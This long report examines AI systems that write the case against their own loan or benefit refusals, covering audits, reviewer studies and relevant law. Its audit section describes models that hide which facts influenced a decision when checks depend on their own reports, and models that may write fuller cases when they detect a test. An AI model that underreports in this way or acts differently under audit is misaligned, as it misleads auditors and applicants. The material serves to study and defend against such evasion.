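Suppose a fact flips the decision half the time and the auditor reruns the decision three times. The average penalty is 0.083 for an honest report of 0.5 and 0.333 for a false report of 0, so the model does better by being honest if the auditor checks the fact whatever the model reports. But if she checks only facts the model reports as important, the false report incurs no penalty. Rewarding the model for every fact it reports doesn't solve this, because the model then gains by overstating the influence of facts that had none.

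The remedy is to choose some checks independently of the report. Zhang and colleagues simulated a reporter that maximized only its score. When the checks were chosen based on its report, it reported 37% of the facts as having no influence. When they spread a tenth of the checks evenly over all the facts, about 98% of its reports were truthful. This did not require more checks in total.

Five real language models usually chose to hide influences when the prompt listed the payoff of each option, but they adapted much less when it only described how the auditor chose her checks. That is reassuring for a model that hasn't been trained against such an audit, but training by reward could make a model hide influences more often even if it never works out the payoffs. If the bank uses audit results as a training score, some checks should always cover facts that the opposing case doesn't mention.

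### Explanations shaped by their provider

A bank itself can also weaken an opposing case by choosing what the system may say. Research on this risk began with explanations of older statistical models. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) gave its name to the practice of creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. The paper's program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate an unfair model but look fairer than it is. A company can then present one of these lists as its explanation of the model.

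LaundryML was tested on a model that predicted whether people had high incomes. The model predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, with a gap of 13 percentage points. LaundryML found a rule list that agreed with the model on 91% of people and had a gap of only 6 points. It also found individual explanations for 2,634 women whom the model had classed as low earners. For each woman, it found rules that gave her the same result but showed no gap between men and women among people like her.

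A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that such explanations can also fit later cases and even other models. This makes them hard to detect, because an auditor can't rely on a false explanation failing to fit new decisions.

Counterfactual explanations can also be manipulated. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained loan and crime models to mislead a common type of search, which starts from a person's data and makes small changes until the decision flips. In their loan example, an auditor who ran the search found that men and women needed changes of about the same size to be approved. But when the researchers first altered each man's age by half a year, the search found that much smaller changes were enough. Across their experiments, such small alterations made the changes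 needed by the favoured group 2 to 20 times smaller, and the models lost no accuracy. Starting the search from slightly randomised data made the manipulation less effective.

A provider may be able to weaken the case without tampering with anything. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that some counterfactual tools let the user choose which facts an explanation may mention. If the bank excludes sex and race, no explanation will reveal discrimination.

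Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that no rule about explanations can close this gap. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the provider can choose among many defensible ones. On a standard set of German credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank that expects a complaint can pick the one that helps the applicant least. They conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore its explanations and test its decisions directly.

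That is good advice for auditors, and much of the testing described above follows it. It helps applicants less, because they can't run experiments on the bank's model. An opposing case also differs from the explanations that Bordt and colleagues criticise, because outsiders can check many of its claims, such as whether a default is really the applicant's. But their argument applies to reversal criteria. A bank could truthfully promise approval to anyone who doubles their income without mentioning that proof of a mistaken default would also be enough.

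### Making the audit harder to fool

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) responds to Bordt and colleagues by using cryptography to try to limit how a dishonest provider can cheat. The bank publishes a code that commits it to one model without revealing how the model works. It then supplies a mathematical proof with each explanation, showing that it applied an agreed method to that model. In the paper's tests, the proof took at most a minute and a half to produce and about a tenth of a second to check.

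This rules out using one model for decisions and a more presentable one for explanations. The loan audit depends on this because it compares a published case with one from a neutral session, and the comparison is uninformative if different models wrote them. But a correct computation can still produce an unhelpful explanation, and Yadav and colleagues tested models far smaller than the language models that would write opposing cases.

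A provider may also behave well only while someone is watching. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

A provider can cheat its way through an audit by changing very few answers. Suppose an auditor sends 400 cases, 200 from each of two groups, and the gap between their approval rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by half a point, so the provider needs to change only two. The auditor could include 20 cases whose true answers she already knows, but she would catch the cheating only about 10% of the time. If the provider had to change 20 answers, she would catch it 64% of the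 time.

Godinot and colleagues therefore make the provider answer a much larger set of queries. The auditor retrieves only the answers she wants, using a cryptographic method called private information retrieval to keep her choice secret. A provider that wants to be confident of passing then has to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch. They developed the method for yes-or-no decisions, but a similar arrangement might work for opposing cases. The bank would write opposing cases for several thousand files without knowing which few the auditor will read.

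### What remains uncertain

Even if the bank doesn't know about the audit, the model may detect signs of a test and write a fuller case than it would for a real applicant.

The neutral session is also an imperfect standard of comparison, because training may have made the model reluctant to criticise the bank's decisions in any setting. If so, it will hold back there too, and the auditor will count the faults it conceals as faults it didn't find. The 24 omissions in the invented audit are therefore a minimum, apart from chance variation. Running the neutral session on a copy of the model from before the bank's own training might uncover more, but an omission rate still wouldn't prove intent.

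Planted defects don't help with questions of judgement, either in an audit or in training. A system could mention our applicant's rent but argue the point badly. To test for this, reviewers could compare the published argument with one from a neutral session, without knowing which is which. If they consistently found the neutral version more convincing, the bank's instructions or training would probably be weakening the system's cases, even when no fact was missing.

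## How opposing cases change reviewers' judgements

A reviewer can find an argument convincing and still reach the wrong verdict. An opposing case is worth giving to reviewers if it leads them to reverse more wrong refusals without reversing many more sound ones. If it only makes them less sure of every refusal, it doesn't make their verdicts more accurate. The evidence covers only how people and models judge an answer after reading arguments against it, which is one part of the proposal.

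### Considering the opposite

People tend to read new evidence as support for what they already believe. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried to correct this in two experiments, one on evidence about social issues and the other on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. They either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than instructions to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Telling a loan reviewer to be fair will therefore probably do less than giving her a specific reason why the default might belong to someone other than our applicant.

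Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found a similar benefit for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. When experts listed arguments against the number, their estimates drifted less. The bank's figure of 0.62 could anchor a reviewer in the same way.

The closest legal test had weaker results. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, sent Swedish judges a mock assault case in which one witness had been in prison for arms trafficking. The judges said how much this damaged his credibility, some after writing down reasons why it would and would not matter. Seven of the 143 professional judges who wrote no reasons held that the conviction counted clearly or strongly against him, compared with none of the 96 who wrote them. But the share who considered the conviction irrelevant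 was nearly the same in both groups (76% and 79%), and the exercise made no noticeable difference among 372 lay judges. The professional judges who were asked to write reasons also returned the questionnaire less often, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

In these last two studies, people had to think of the objections themselves. An opposing case saves reviewers that effort and can include objections they would have missed, but they may think less when reading objections than when writing their own.

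### Assigned and sincere dissent

A system that has to oppose every decision is a devil's advocate, and the psychologist Charlan Nemeth has found that assigned opposition stimulates less thought than sincere opposition. *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her account of one experiment. Each participant favoured low compensation in a legal case and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, another person, B, argued for high compensation. B's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed B meant them, while others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

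Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, looked at the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Sincere dissent did better than a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and even one known to agree with it. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says one reason is that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending".

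A reviewer who knows that the bank's system objects to every refusal may similarly treat its objections as a formality. But Nemeth's experiments measured people's thoughts and ideas, not whether their verdicts were right, and the default on the file belongs to the same person whether or not the objector is sincere. Our applicant also disagrees with the refusal herself, so if she receives the opposing case first, picks the objections she believes and adds her rent record, the reviewer hears from a sincere dissenter. That is a reason to send her the case as well as attach it to the file, although no study has tested whether this makes reviewers take the objections more seriously.

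### Arguments for both answers

People often accept a model's wrong answer because it comes with a fluent explanation, a problem known as overreliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made them rely more on right and wrong answers alike. One remedy may be to show people arguments for both possible answers.

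In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tried this with an early version of ChatGPT. Eighty people judged whether tricky claims were true, with one of five kinds of help. The table separates the claims that ChatGPT's ordinary explanation got right from those it got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
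|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Showing people arguments for both answers kept them from accepting many of ChatGPT's errors but also led them to reject more of its correct answers. The arguments did no better than Wikipedia passages, though people took two and a half times as long to read the passages as to read ChatGPT's ordinary explanation.

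Part of the difficulty was that ChatGPT could argue well for a falsehood. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre had the third-most wins in history. He ranks fifth, but ChatGPT confidently repeated "third" when arguing for the claim. At other times ChatGPT argued so badly for the wrong answer that both arguments supported the right one, and people used this as a clue. Current models argue much better, and training them to be persuasive would remove more of these clues, so a reviewer could no longer infer from a weak opposing case that the refusal was probably sound.

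In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) came closer to testing an opposing case, because their participants saw the model's answer as well as the arguments about it. They gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems with answers that were too hard for most of them to check. Half of the model's answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
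|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Arguments for it | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because people who read the model's full reasoning judged correctly just as often. People who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than those readers did, but also fewer right ones. Their gain over people who saw only the answer could also be due to chance, since each condition had only about 200 judgements.

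People who said they already knew the solution were right 80% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 62% of the time when they also saw both sides. These groups were small, but extra arguments may confuse reviewers who don't need them.

### When the two sides answer each other

In a debate, each side can also reply to the other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on 507 people divided among five procedures. The questions concerned unfamiliar technologies, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Participants assigned to a debate picked one of two statements, read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. In the comparison procedure, consultancy,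 a single copy argued for one statement and the participant could ask it questions.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The gain after debate is statistically significant, but random guessing would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50% on average, so debate took people less than eight points above guessing. The consultancy group started near 50%, so guessing could not have produced a similar gain there. With roughly 100 people per procedure, the final nine-point gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

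The results for confidence are more encouraging. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate. Among people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61% of verdicts were right. Of the 28% of verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, so debate left people with some sense of when they were right. Si and colleagues found no such benefit from two-sided arguments. People who read these were less confident than people who read Wikipedia passages, both when their verdicts were right and when they were wrong.

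A bank could send uncertain verdicts to more reviewers. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy, as 63.0% of people were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Having reviewers vote separately would be cheaper and apparently no less accurate.

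### Style and speaking order

Debate is only useful if the judge responds to the evidence more than to how each side presents it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* with detective stories whose culprits were known. Two models used the same facts to argue that different suspects were guilty. In most debates, one side also tried to sway the judge by fixing attention on an early piece of information, using faulty logic, adopting professional jargon, or writing more. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named a culprit.

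The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Switching a device from one side to the other moved verdicts by twice as much, about 17 points. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

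Only 30% of readers correctly identified which side had used a device. Those readers chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Noticing the device may help people resist it, but a bank can't count on its reviewers to notice.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But each of the four stories kept the same order in every debate, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier. A bank can avoid this problem by varying whether reviewers see its defence of the refusal or the opposing case first.

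### When the reviewer is a model

Carro and colleagues also used models as judges, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models' training data probably covered most of the facts already, so debate could add little. All of these judges are much less capable than current models.

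Using several copies of one model as a panel did not help. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, outnumbered judges gave up right answers 26% of the time and switched from wrong answers to right ones 18% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, outnumbered judges gave up right answers less often (19%) than they corrected wrong ones (26%).

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They compared debate with consultancy using five pairs of models. In each pair, a stronger model wrote and criticised answers, and a weaker one judged them. They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on right and wrong answers, which stops a judge from doing well by accepting everything. If 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100, its two scores are 0.82 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

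The critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three pairings, though in one of them the gain fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no significant difference in the other two. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge, as mentioned earlier, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. The two pairings with no gain met neither condition. A review of correct verdicts found that one of those judges did its own checking 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% when a critic was present. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

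Where debate helped, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before, which is the pattern an appeals process needs. However, these critics could agree with an answer, so an objection from them was a sign that something was wrong. A system trained to argue against its own decisions objects to sound and unsound refusals alike, so the reviewer learns nothing from the fact that it objects and has to check its arguments.

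In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who also read the replies. One good opposing case may therefore be enough for a model reviewer, without rounds of argument between the bank's system and its critic.

### Model judges and skilled advocates

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* measures how much a model judge's verdict depends on who argues the case. It uses 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judges (some of them the same model with a different reasoning setting) decided between them. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of n trials against each other, the judge's persuadability is

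|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The score is the difference between an advocate's win rate and one half. Each advocate argues a randomly assigned side, so if their skill doesn't affect the judge's decisions, each should win about half the time and score about 0. Winning 75 of 100 trials gives a score of 0.25. When the strongest and weakest advocates were compared, the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, so the stronger one won between 63% and 91% of the time. A bank could therefore gain an advantage by using a better model to defend a refusal than to argue against it.

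Skill depended on more than style. When the same model argued both sides, the version that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case won more often in all eight comparisons, usually by a small margin.

A low score doesn't prove that a judge has sound views of its own. GPT-5 nano had one of the lowest scores at its lowest reasoning setting, but it changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the researchers reversed the order of the parties. It seems it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. The steadiest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still changed its verdict in 11% of trials. These hard cases had no agreed answer, so a changed verdict is not an error in itself, but the order of the parties should not decide an appeal. A bank can run a model reviewer in both orders and send the file to a person if the verdicts differ.

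A reviewer's judgement also depends on how it receives the opposing case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first decided each case without seeing any arguments. It then switched in 11% of trials when it saw an argument for the other side in a new conversation, and in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its verdict. The researchers attribute this difference to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Models from some other developers were less likely to switch in the second arrangement, so the effect is not general. Still, a model reviewer should probably read the refusal, its defence and the opposing case together in a new conversation before it gives any verdict.

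### Short claims that a reviewer can check

An objection improves accuracy if reviewers are more likely to accept it when the refusal is wrong than when it is sound. General rhetoric fails this test. An opposing case for our applicant might include this:

> The evidence for this refusal is unsound. Linking records by name is unreliable, and no responsible lender would let one unverified adverse entry outweigh a consistent history of handling money well.

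The same paragraph would be just as persuasive on behalf of someone who really did default. A better version would be:

> The file links the default to the applicant by name only. You can compare the date of birth on the default record with hers. If they differ, the default is not hers, and the estimate without it is 0.74.

This tells the reviewer what to look at, and it leads to different results for the two applicants.

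Several of the experiments favour the checkable version. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. In the detective stories, people who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may have been more careful readers, so directing everyone to such evidence might help less. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a critic's claims help only if the judge checks them, and a reviewer is more likely to do so if the check takes only a minute.

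People don't always use the sources they are given, however. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who had both its explanation and the Wikipedia passages were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had only the passages. The explanation seems to have drawn some of them away from the evidence. An objection should therefore point to one entry in the file and say little else. The 11-point estimate for length in the detective stories also supports brevity, although the longer arguments there also contained an extra reason.

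A reviewer can easily check that our applicant's bank statements show 60 monthly rent payments, two of them late, and that the estimate takes no account of rent. It is harder to establish how much those payments should count. The opposing case can present these points separately, so that a strong payment record doesn't make a weak argument about its importance look proven. The bank's defence should follow the same format and length limit, or it will have a rhetorical advantage.

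### Overturning decisions that were right

Even a good opposing case will sometimes persuade a reviewer to reverse a sound refusal. Let w be the share of refusals under review that are wrong. Let c be the increase in the chance that the reviewer reverses a wrong refusal after reading both sides instead of the bank's side alone, and d the increase in the chance that she reverses a sound one. Reading both sides reduces the total number of errors if

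wc > (1 − w)d

which means that w must be greater than d / (c + d). Three of the experiments give rough values for c and d.

| Experiment | c | d | Fewer errors if the share of wrong decisions is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, people | 21 points | 14 points | 40% |
| Palod and colleagues, people | 11 points | 6 points | 36% |
| Elasky and colleagues, models, in the three pairings with a gain | 7 to 10 points | about 0 | any share |

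Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals under review are wrong. At the rates Si and colleagues report, the opposing cases would lead reviewers to reverse 21 more of the wrong refusals and 126 more of the sound ones. At the rates Palod and colleagues report, reviewers would reverse 11 more wrong refusals and 57 more sound ones. Carro and colleagues report that debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed, but most of their participants started out wrong, where two-sided arguments should do best.

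The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful. If wrongly refusing a disabled person's benefit does ten times as much harm as wrongly granting one, an agency should accept up to ten mistaken reversals for each correct one. Even the rates from Si and colleagues, which give six mistaken reversals for each correct one, would then be acceptable. A bank that lends to people who can't repay loses money and may leave them in debt, so it has less reason to accept so many mistaken reversals. The share of wrong decisions, w, also depends on who asks for a review. If only people with good grounds ask, w will be higher than among refusals in general, but it will fall if every refused applicant receives a persuasive case and sends it in.

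Loan reviewers may do better than the people in these experiments. Palod and colleagues chose problems that their participants couldn't check, whereas a loan reviewer can check the default record. Si and colleagues' participants saw two arguments without learning which answer ChatGPT favoured, so they lacked a useful clue that a loan reviewer would have. A reversal criterion also limits the damage from rhetoric, because it requires a reversal only after someone has established the relevant fact. Reviewers are therefore most likely to reverse sound refusals over questions of judgement, such as the rent.

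The bank can measure c and d before it adopts opposing cases. It would use some files known to be sound and some with a planted error, and randomly give reviewers either its defence alone or its defence with an opposing case. The sound files matter as much as the faulty ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mistaken reversals from 5% to 10%, the bank would need about 430 sound files in each group.

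## Legal duties and the handling of appeals

A bank can choose to produce opposing cases, but a refused applicant can insist only on what the law gives her. European, California and Colorado law each provide some of what she would need to challenge a decision, such as access to the data behind it or a review by a person, but none requires the decision-maker to argue against its own decision. The closest duty applies to lawyers who ask a court for an order while the other side is absent.

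### European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 16 lets her correct errors. Our applicant could use these rights to find the default on her file and have it removed, but they would not require the bank to ask about her rent.

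The EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as meaningful information in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn the data into that result. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court added that explaining how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

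An explanation of how different data would have changed the result is close to a reversal criterion, but it describes how the system behaves and doesn't commit the decision-maker to anything. A bank could also meet the standard by giving the true example that helps the applicant least.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only automated decisions, but it can still apply when a person signs off on the result. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. People can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

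Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an institution bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit, hiring and public benefits, even if a person makes the final decision. The affected person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the institution does not have to give her reasons against it.

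Under the 2024 text of the Act, Article 86 was to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. Article 86 covers only those systems, so a postponement would make the right hard to use until those rules applied, even if the article itself took effect on schedule.

### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover systems that replace human decision-making, and only at businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. People can find out what the system produced about them, how it processed their information and how the business used the result. The business must also let them opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.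 Some hiring and admissions tools are exempt from this last duty if they work for their purpose without unlawful discrimination.

Colorado's law is broader, and its history has confused people. The state passed an AI act in 2024 that was due to start on June 30, 2026. A federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), and on May 14 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The duties in the replacement begin on January 1, 2027, but Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) still gave the old date on June 8.

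The attorney general published draft rules under the new law in August and a revised draft in October. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that the office adopted a third version on November 19, though the rules were not yet final in early December. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI pauses enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision.

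The statute covers any system whose output plays more than a trivial part in a decision and affects its outcome, so it includes cases where an official makes the decision based on a model's recommendation. It applies to areas including lending, employment, housing, insurance, health care and public benefits. After an unfavourable decision, the institution has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it to the person affected. She can then ask to see and correct her data, although the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores. She can also request a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, and must consider the available primary evidence and not simply defer to the system.

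| Law | Counterarguments | Missing evidence | Reversal criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | None | Shows the data on file, so people can spot errors | May require an account of how different data would change the result |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | None | None | None |
| California | None | Shows how the system processed a person's information | None |
| Colorado statute | None | Lets people see and correct their data | None |
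| Colorado's August draft rules | None | Also requires a list of missing information, if its absence caused the refusal | Requires a new decision on corrected data, but no promise beforehand |

Colorado also requires developers to tell their customers what a system's known limitations are and when not to use it. A reviewer needs this information about the system's general weaknesses, but it doesn't identify what may be wrong with the decision to refuse a particular applicant.

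Enforcement in Colorado is fairly mild. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the attorney general enforces the law, and the law gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before taking action.

### The refused loan under Colorado's draft

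The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) details how an appeal would work. The attorney general's office later revised the draft, so the adopted rules may differ on some points. It is still useful for testing how much an appellant can do without an opposing case.

The draft handles the namesake's default well. If the bank got the record from another company and has nothing to support its accuracy, the applicant's statement that it is wrong would be enough to establish that. The bank might reply that the other company's record is itself support, in which case she would have to send proof. Once the bank corrects the file, it must decide again with the correct data and send her the result. The new estimate would clear the threshold, but the bank has no duty to tell her beforehand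 that this one correction would be enough.

Her rent is a harder case. Under the draft, a company that refuses someone because of incomplete information must say so and list what it would have needed. For example, an employer that drops a job applicant for this reason might have to ask for five years of employment history and all current professional licences. But the bank can say that its file on our applicant was complete, because the model had every input it uses and rent isn't one of them. The draft also lets a lender rely on the notice that federal credit law already requires, as long as it adds information about the system and the applicant's rights, and the lender would not have to add the list of missing information.

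She could still bring up her rent in a human review, but the kind of review she gets depends on what she writes. In one of the draft's examples, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because of recorded rule violations. The tenant asks for her data and sees that the record leaves out investigations that cleared her. Rerunning the system would not help because it would still lack those findings, so the reviewer has to consider her evidence directly. In another example, a shop refuses a customer a credit card and the customer simply asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at other evidence.

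Our applicant may get the second kind of review if she writes only that the system made a mistake. She has a good claim to the first kind if she writes that the system had no record of her five years of rent payments and attaches bank statements. An opposing case would show her which facts to mention. Without one, two people with equally strong evidence could get different reviews because only one of them knew how to phrase the request.

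The bank could also try to refuse a review as commercially unreasonable. It would have to prove this with specific evidence, and the draft lists factors to weigh, including the harm, the cost and the size of the company. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, such as housing, but this presumption probably doesn't cover the refusal of a personal loan.

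The process can also be slow. The adopted deadlines that Staney reports allow 30 days for the first notice and 45 days from a request to the end of a human review, so an applicant who requests a review on the day she gets the notice could still wait 75 days in total. The August draft would suspend the effects of a decision during a review where possible. This would help someone whose benefit is about to stop, but not someone who was refused a loan, because suspending the refusal wouldn't grant the loan.

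### What appellants need to know

Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on the October draft by Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who works on the information people need to contest decisions. Thornhill points out that an applicant learns little if told only that an employer considered "employment information". An applicant who knows that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve can ask whether the record is right, whether the employer applied the requirement correctly, and whether it drew a fair conclusion.

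Thornhill also distinguishes the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. If a model gives a job applicant a low score for experience and a manager rejects her because of that score, she may want to dispute the score or the manager's reliance on it. The model can produce a case only against the score, so the manager would have to add reasons for relying on it, and perhaps reasons for doubting it.

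The comment recommends protection while a review is pending and records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker considered. These proposals are based on a conceptual framework, and Thornhill does not test them on appellants. The tenant example gives some support to the emphasis on specifics, because the tenant could build her case only after she saw the individual entries. But she also had to request her data, notice the gap and find the evidence. People who are ill, short of time or unused to official documents may need help with this. An opposing case should therefore include a reference for each record and the address of whoever can correct it, so that it is easy to pass on to an adviser.

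### When lawyers must help the other side

The law has long required some people to disclose material that hurts their own side. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 US Supreme Court decision, prosecutors must give the defence favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment. Withholding it violates the defendant's rights even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Later decisions define evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. They also make prosecutors responsible for favourable evidence that the police hold.

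If this duty applied to lending, the bank would have to disclose a note in another department's files saying that the default might be someone else's, even if the lending team had never seen the note. But prosecutors don't have to write the defence's arguments, and *Brady* does not generally require them to search for helpful evidence that the government doesn't hold. The duty therefore corresponds to only part of an opposing case.

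If the defence discovers that the prosecution withheld material evidence, a court can overturn the conviction and the prosecutor may face professional discipline, though individual prosecutors are largely immune from claims for damages. The main weakness of this system is that the defence may never learn what it didn't receive. The prosecutor also has to judge before the trial whether evidence could change the result, while trying to win the case. A bank would be in the same position if it alone decided which doubts about its decisions were serious enough to share, which is why audits with planted defects matter.

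Lawyers have a wider duty when they ask a judge for an order without the other side present, for instance to freeze a person's assets before that person can move them. The American Bar Association's model rules require the lawyer to tell the judge all known material facts, including unfavourable ones. English courts go further. In *Siporex v Comdel* (1986), the court held that a party seeking such an order must investigate its claim properly, identify likely defences, and point out the crucial arguments on both sides. It is not enough to hand over documents in which the judge might find these arguments.

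This comes very close to an opposing case. It is required because the absent person can't correct the record or supply what is missing, and the same reason applies to automated decisions. Our applicant couldn't do either when the bank's model refused her. The lawyer addresses a neutral judge, but the bank both argues for the refusal and makes the decision, which seems to strengthen the case for disclosure.

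English courts can cancel an order because the party that obtained it left out important facts, even if a full account might also have justified it. This gives lawyers a reason to disclose weaknesses that they expect the judge to dismiss. A similar penalty could apply if a bank knew of a serious doubt about its decision and left it out of the opposing case. The applicant could get a new decision from an independent reviewer at the bank's expense, without having to prove that the doubt would have changed the result. Automatically approving the loan would be a worse penalty, because it could leave her with a debt she can't repay.

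### Designing a requirement

A first requirement would best suit decisions that do serious harm when wrong and depend on facts someone can check. Ending a disability benefit meets both conditions. Rejecting one of 500 job applicants may also do harm, but the decision often depends on how applicants compare, so a good argument for one doesn't show that she should have been chosen over the others. For such decisions, a list of the recorded facts that counted against the applicant would be more useful than a full argument.

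A requirement for loans and benefits might read:

> With any refusal, the institution must send the person (a) the recorded facts that counted most against them and the source of each; (b) the kinds of evidence that could help them but that the system did not have; and (c) every fact in (a) whose correction would be enough to reverse the decision. It must keep a dated copy. On request, it must send its strongest arguments for reversal.

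Point (c) prevents the bank from choosing only the condition that helps the applicant least. The bank's software can test it by correcting one listed entry at a time and rerunning the model, which takes five runs for five entries. Testing every pair as well would take ten more.

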